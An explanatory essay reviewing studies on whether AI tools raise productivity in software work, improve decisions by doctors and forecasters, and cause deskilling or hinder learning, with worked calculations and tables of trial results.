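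The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They gained 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's software but only about 12 per cent in parts created before 2022, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced people worked on mature projects.

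One drawback of the company's higher output was that people checked a smaller share of it. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company didn't have to undo changes any more often than before, which is reassuring, though some faults take years to surface.

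### Do beginners or experts gain more?

In customer support, beginners clearly gain more than experienced workers, but the evidence on software is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers, while managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained the most. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, who may or may not be less skilled.

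Percentages can also mislead, because AI can help the least productive people most in percentage terms and still widen the gap between them and everyone else. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217 per cent, from an average of 0.4 a week, while the most active quarter raised theirs by 62 per cent, from an average of 20.7. Very roughly, that is one extra commit a week for the first group and 13 for the second.

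### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak link. If a job needs both AI-assisted work and human work, speeding up the first soon leaves people waiting for the second. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Extra code can make up for a shortage of reviewing if the elasticity is high, but if it is close to zero, extra code is as useless without more reviewing as extra bicycle frames are without more wheels. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low.

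An illustrative calculation shows what that means. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work, H the amount of human work, and *a* the weight on the AI-assisted part. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (a·A⁻³ + (1 − a)·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose both kinds of work matter equally, so *a* is 0.5, and both start at 1. Output is then 1 as well. Now let AI raise A to 2.8, the same as a 180 per cent increase, while H stays at 1:

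1. A⁻³ is 1 divided by 2.8³, or about 0.046.
2. Half of 0.046 plus half of 1 is about 0.523.
3. Raising 0.523 to the power −1/3 gives about 1.24.

Output has risen by 24 per cent. If A became infinite, its term would vanish and output would reach only 1.26. So once AI has nearly tripled its part of the work, further progress on that part, however large, adds less than 2 per cent to output. Making the human part 10 per cent faster would raise output much more, from 1.24 to about 1.36.

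The appendix to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives the same ceiling of 26 per cent for these values. The paper's full model is more complicated, because work passes through five such steps on its way from lines of code to a release. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing the code, and got a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage at each step. Applying the formula five times with those values gives the predictions in the third column:

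| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | All AI tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

The fit is decent, but it uses two adjustable numbers and only six data points, all from one tool, so it is hardly proof. With these values, a tool that produced unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by less than 10 per cent. Agents have already raised releases by more than that, probably because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore applies only while people still do that later work themselves.

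The calculation also assumes that people don't change how they spend their time. But a programmer who saves an hour on writing code can spend it on reviewing. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises managers to make a similar change by having smaller teams and putting more resources into the final stages, where work gets stuck. METR (2026) has used the same kind of formula to ask how much more valuable a researcher becomes by writing eight times as much code.

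These results support a modest version of Andreessen's premise that AI augments human intelligence. People produce more with AI tools, and in some jobs a lot more. The evidence that other people benefit in proportion is much weaker, as Alibaba's returning customers and the unused apps suggest. The results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change better, except that the later tools are removing some of the bottlenecks that slow it down.

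Weak links should slow down harmful projects too. If a poisoner needs rare materials and practical skill as well as information, a chatbot that lets him read three times as fast won't speed up his plot by as much. But some crimes need very little human work. A fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't need a colleague to review them and doesn't care if nearly all of them fail. Legitimate work has more steps at which someone might stop it, and people in a hurry can remove those steps. The software company in He and colleagues' study removed some of them when it let AI take over reviewing. This gets rid of a bottleneck with little harm if the AI reviewers are good, but if they aren't, the company's mistakes will also reach customers faster.

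### Can we see it in national statistics?

American productivity grew quickly in 2026. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it rose by 2.4 per cent. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

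These figures don't show whether AI caused the improvement on the previous cycle. ChatGPT came out about three years into the period since 2019, and productivity has grown this fast for long periods without chatbots. Productivity also depends on investment, on who has a job and on how busy firms are. The figures don't separate firms that use AI from firms that don't, and nobody can observe how the American economy of 2026 would have done without AI.

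The statistics are also too noisy to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose every American worker saved the 2.8 per cent of working hours that Danish users reported, and used the time to produce more. Output per hour would rise by about 3 per cent. Spread over three years, that would add roughly one percentage point to annual growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for the third quarter by more than that, from 3.6 per cent to 4.9. It also revised its figure for the year, from the 2.1 per cent reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4.

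Slow growth wouldn't have settled the question either. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". As with electric motors, the gains from computers came only when firms reorganised their work and trained their staff. Firms that are still learning to use AI may be spending time and money now on gains that will appear later.

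The figures on pay give less support to Andreessen's expectation that everyone will share the gains through cheaper goods and new work. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Workers' share of what businesses produced fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the Bureau's records began in 1947. AI may have had little to do with that, but if it is already making American workers much more productive, they have not yet seen much of the benefit in their pay.

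## Do people make better decisions with AI tools?

People also use AI to help them decide whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia, or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. How much it helps depends on what you compare the result with. A person can do much better with AI than without it, which is called augmentation, but still fall short of synergy, where the two together beat whichever does better alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 per cent of diagnoses right alone, an AI gets 90 per cent, and the doctor gets 80 per cent when she uses the AI. She has gained ten points, but she would have gained twenty by copying the AI's answers.

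### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

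To compare such different experiments, they used Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores tend to be from the average. A small correction adjusts for experiments with few participants.

g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the pair scored 5 points above the baseline. The pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, which is a fairly large gain. They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 and a range of uncertainty from −0.39 to −0.07. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs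 for the comparison with the better of the two.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Results included | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Tasks that people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Tasks that the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

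The gain in creating content is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference in results between creating content and making decisions probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea and leave the AI to fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

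It also mattered whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people identified 81 per cent of birds in photographs and the AI identified 73 per cent. Together they identified 90 per cent. When people from the same pool tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they got 55 per cent right. The AI got 73 per cent, and the two together got 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no clear difference.

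The search for these experiments ended seven months after ChatGPT came out, so they don't show how well people work with current language models. A modern chatbot can discuss a problem rather than just give a verdict, which might help. But AI now beats people at many more tasks, and in the experiments, people working with AI did worse than AI alone on tasks where AI was better than people.

### How a person can make a good AI worse

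Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. A person looks at each answer and either accepts it or rejects it and works out her own. She accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. When she works out her own answer, she is right 60 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 50 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

1. Of the AI's 850 right answers, she accepts 680 and sets aside 170. She gets 102 of those right anyway and 68 wrong.
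2. Of its 150 wrong answers, she accepts 90 and sets aside 60. She gets 30 of those right.
3. The pair therefore gets 680 + 102 + 30 = 812 questions right, or about 81 per cent.

If she were equally good at these questions without the AI, she would get 510 + 75 = 585 right on her own, or 58.5 per cent. Using the AI would then raise her score by nearly 23 points. Her score with the AI is still nearly four points below the AI's score alone, because she corrects 30 of its wrong answers but replaces 68 of its right answers with wrong ones.

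To beat the AI, she has to repair more answers than she spoils. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of its right and wrong answers that she accepts. Let *h* be how often she is right after setting aside a right answer, and *k* how often after setting aside a wrong one. The pair wins when

(1 − p)(1 − b)k > p(1 − a)(1 − h)

If she changes one rate and leaves the others alone, she needs a big improvement:

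| Rate | In the example | Needed for the pair to win |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (*a*) | 80% | Above 91% |
| Wrong answers she accepts (*b*) | 60% | Below about 9% |
| Her accuracy after setting aside a right answer (*h*) | 60% | Above 82% |
| Her accuracy after setting aside a wrong answer (*k*) | 50% | Even 100% is not enough |
| The AI's own accuracy (*p*) | 85% | Below 71% |

Two smaller changes together would also be enough. If she accepted 90 per cent of the AI's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, she would correct 45 of her mistakes and introduce 34 new ones, and the pair would score 86 per cent. She needs to get better at telling good answers from bad ones, which she won't do simply by trusting the AI more or trusting it less.

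The last row of the table helps explain why people improved the results of weaker AIs and worsened those of stronger ones. With the same habits, this person would improve the results of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. As AI gets better, there are fewer mistakes for her to correct and more right answers that she might wrongly change.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile despite lower accuracy if she prevents rare but terrible errors. In this example, the pair is the better choice if the mistakes she fixes are, on average, more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the ones she introduces (68 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.3).

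### Doctors with AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's medical history, or both. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the medical history did.

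The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of the benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse.

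Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having pneumonia. Then she sees a shadow that raises the odds to three to one, or 75 per cent. The AI also reports 75 per cent, because of the same shadow. If she treats this as independent evidence, she will triple the odds again, to nine to one, and become 90 per cent sure, though she has learned nothing new.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

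Language models have had similar problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors given GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it didn't establish why they gained so little from a model that scored much higher on its own.

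Doctors can also trust AI too much. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the 40 wrong, so real systems should mislead doctors less often.

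AI has helped doctors more when it draws their attention to something they can check. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40 to 55 per cent. A doctor can quickly judge whether a marked spot is a growth, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain the difference, though nobody has tested it directly.

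The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial used an AI to mark suspicious areas and give each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. With the AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do.

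The extra cancers found at screening could just be harmless ones, so the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI caused radiologists to miss many more dangerous cancers. With AI, screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. Part of the benefit came from using the AI to choose which scans needed a second reader.

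### A safety net in Nairobi

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult. It uses a language model to read their notes as they type, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but have to read and acknowledge a red one before continuing, and they still make the decision themselves.

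*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the officers who had the tool. Patients were about as likely to feel better in either group. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics, or for OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model.

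Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found a similar result in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, against 2.0 per cent of other patients. Adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

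One reason may be that officers often disregarded good advice. Experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed about 20 per cent of them and ignored 23 per cent. Treatment also rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement.

The trial counted treatment failures over two weeks, so it could also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits the tool with stopping her from sending the child home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The tool costs about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

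### Why no simple rule guarantees a better decision

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a doctor and an AI cannot reliably avoid these problems by following a rule such as averaging their estimates or going with whichever is more confident.

Their theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and to partners who are calibrated, meaning that things they give a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time. Any fixed rule for turning the partners' estimates into an answer will do worse than the least accurate partner in some situation, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

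A small example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that 15 patients are ill:

| Number of patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

Both partners are calibrated. Each gives ten patients a 90 per cent chance of being ill, and nine of them are. Each gives the other five a 40 per cent chance, and two of them are ill. If each calls a patient ill when the chance is above 50 per cent, each gets 12 of the 15 right. But if they average their estimates, the two patients they disagree about both come out at 65 per cent, so the same rule wrongly calls both ill and gets only 11 right. Following the more confident partner gives the same result.

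The theorem shows only that calibration in both partners doesn't guarantee that such rules will work. They may still work in most cases. Data on the partners' past disagreements would help. If the doctor and the AI learned that patients they disagree about tend to be healthy, they would get 13 right, more than either gets alone. It also helps if their mistakes are independent.

The theorem has one exception. Deferring to a calibrated partner who is completely certain is always safe, so one partner can make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. Penda's red alerts work roughly this way, but they weren't certain, since the experts judged about 4 per cent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

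### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because neither the person nor the AI can look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. In November 2023, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people six questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 that followed the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Others had one told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The comparison group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

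The good GPT-4 assistant reduced people's errors by 24 per cent and the bad one by 28 per cent. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the result. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent. The researchers chose this check after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight.

Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped even though its own forecasts were often terrible. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the good assistant. People could enter any number, so perhaps even a biased assistant kept some of them from guessing wildly. This is still weak evidence for AI advice, because the study shows a gain for members of the public, most of whom probably had little forecasting experience, and only compared with a worse chatbot.

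By 2026 AI could compete with the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, had also ranked above the superforecasters for the first time on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Those questions tend to need more judgement than the benchmark's other questions, which are about regular data series such as share prices.

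Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, and the institute had used statistics to estimate how the same people would do on later questions. The superforecasters had mostly worked alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams. Some AI systems also had access to market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had almost perfectly matched the prices it was given, so it may have been copying the crowd's judgement.

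Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead, but its objections are reasonable, and the institute acknowledges the problem with the old baseline. Good Judgment also points out that the professional forecasters of Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest, but those contests took place in 2024 and 2025, so they are out of date too. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should be a fairer test.

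### Three ways to use the same AI

A small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), found that people often don't copy AI's forecasts, although most could forecast well by doing so if AI alone is about as good as a superforecaster. Ming asked students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast events on Polymarket, where people bet real money on the news, and gave some of them access to one of four AI models.

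Ming scored them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On her scale of 0 to 100, someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 4 if it happens and 64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
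| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. Ming thinks they used it to confirm what they already believed. The people who reasoned back and forth with it looked for things that might make the forecast wrong, and relied on the AI for data. They beat every model, but only narrowly beat the best two, which scored 4.6. They were more curious than the others, more willing to admit they might be wrong, and better at seeing other people's points of view. Among people using AI, scores on intelligence tests didn't predict accuracy.

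The summary of the paper slightly overstates the results. It describes the people who adopted the AI's answers as matching the model, though their error was nearly twice as large. It also describes the best group as matching or beating the market, though that group did slightly worse. Ming sorted people into groups after watching how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members, so the study can't show that copying the best group's methods would improve anyone else's forecasts.

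Its overall average is easier to interpret. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6 (lower is better), hardly better than the 14.7 of people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Betting markets that mix people and AI don't reliably do better either. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people, AI traders and mixtures of both bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The mixed markets did best in some fields, but markets with only people or only AI did better in others.

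Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events has held so far, because the ForecastBench results suggest a tie and many of the questions weren't political. But the prediction now looks precarious, because AI has caught up with a human record that was once well ahead and is improving faster than people. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the fair comparison is with people who use AI. The results of Ming's best nine forecasters slightly support that reply, but those of the other 33 show that it depends heavily on which people are using the AI.

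### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people are bad at judging AI's advice, one solution is to withhold it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In effect, this is a majority vote in which two people can overrule the AI.

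Berger and colleagues simulated this with more than 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments, on topics including skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be arrested again. Using the tree was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It was usually more accurate even when the AI explained its advice.

The tree works better because people tend to stick with their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80 per cent of the time, but tiebreakers went against it only 47 per cent of the time. The tree still does better overall because the AI was right much more often than not.

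The people in the tree need to be fairly good at the task themselves. Suppose the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. The tree beats the AI when two people are more likely to correct it together than to overrule it wrongly:

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)²

Here *p* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is each person's. With *p* at 85 per cent, *q* has to be above about 70 per cent. If both people are right 80 per cent of the time, the tree is right 91 per cent of the time. If both are right only 58.5 per cent of the time, like the person in the earlier example, the tree's accuracy falls to about 75 per cent. Similarly, when Berger and colleagues tested fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones, some kinds of AI advice with explanations beat the tree.

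In practice, people and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because a blurry image is hard for both, and this reduces the benefit. A rough calculation from Berger and colleagues' averages suggests that the tree did only about as well as the AI alone across all the data. It also needed a second person for 22 to 49 per cent of decisions. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people with advice, so it may be a poor choice where the AI's rare mistakes could kill someone.

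Two radiologists normally read each breast screening scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial that added AI as a third reader. The radiologists didn't see its results, but any scan it scored as risky enough went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional screening. A British evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI. Detection rose by 17.7 per cent and reading time fell by 32 per cent. When the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to adjust its threshold for flagging scans because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

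Developers could also build AI that uses evidence its user hasn't seen. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that radiologists might work better with a slightly weaker AI if it used information they hadn't already seen, because they wouldn't then count the same evidence twice.

Ming tested an AI that helps people think without giving them the answer. Among 30 more forecasters, the share who reasoned back and forth with the AI rose from 21 to 30 per cent. The people who would otherwise have copied its answers did about as badly as people without AI. Users disliked it, rating it between one and two out of ten.

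## Does reliance on AI weaken people's skills and judgement?

Krakauer judges a tool by what people can do once they no longer have it. They may do worse without the tool because of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. A surgeon could get out of practice, and a student could get through a course without learning the subject. AI could also weaken people's judgement while they are still using it, if they stop looking carefully or if its answers keep supporting what they already think.

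### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the installation. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

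The study didn't randomise which doctors got used to AI, so something else could have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that busier doctors may have been more tired. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

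The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The first explanation would also mean that some trials have overestimated the software's benefits, because they compared doctors using it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

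A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who did about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients in the first stage and 27.2 per cent in the last. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's change between the first and last stages was statistically significant.

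A modest loss of skill is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty ranged from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a growth to 12 per cent higher. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last stage, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Harm that wears off sounds more like a habit of looking less carefully than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and in the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI to help them.

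Sánchez's review found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even linked training with AI to better work later, but the study included only six doctors.

### Students who never learn the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who haven't yet learned a skill. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a 2023 randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each 90-minute maths session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook. Others had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, or a "tutor" version that gave hints and was told not to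 give away the answer.

| How pupils practised | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no clear effect on exam scores.

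Bastani and colleagues think the main trouble was that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes seem to explain less of the problem. It gave the right answer only about half the time, but pupils who had used it did not do clearly worse on exam problems when its reasoning on the matching practice problems tended to be wrong.

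The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. The developers in METR's study made a similar mistake about their own speed.

Adults learning at work have had the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package for running several pieces of code at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

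The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Results also differed greatly with how people used the assistant:

| What they used the AI for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
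|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A few questions, then writing all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly finding and fixing errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Writing the code, then explaining it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Writing and explaining code together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Explaining concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may be keener learners anyway. Participants also took the quiz right after working with Trio for at most 35 minutes, and a programmer who used it for months might well catch up.

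Larger and longer studies have found similar results, though with less control over who used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of answers from a commercial maths platform in the nearly three years after ChatGPT came out. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. It also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI were less persistent at later tasks without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, although people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

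### Why some AI tutors help

Other randomised trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses. Across 7,200 students, these tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, expert human tutors and no tutoring among 2,383 people working on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. AI tutoring was about as effective as human tutoring. One AI tutor achieved this for about half a US cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. This is one of the optimists' best arguments, since most families can't afford a private tutor.

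*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports a study of 770 high school students in Taipei on a five-month programming course. All of them had an AI tutor instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order. For the rest, an algorithm set the difficulty of the next problem based on their conversations with the tutor and their attempts. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

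Because all the students in Taipei had the tutor, the trial can't show whether they learned more than they would have without AI. The Hechinger Report also notes that the students had volunteered for an optional course, and many were highly motivated and already knew some programming.

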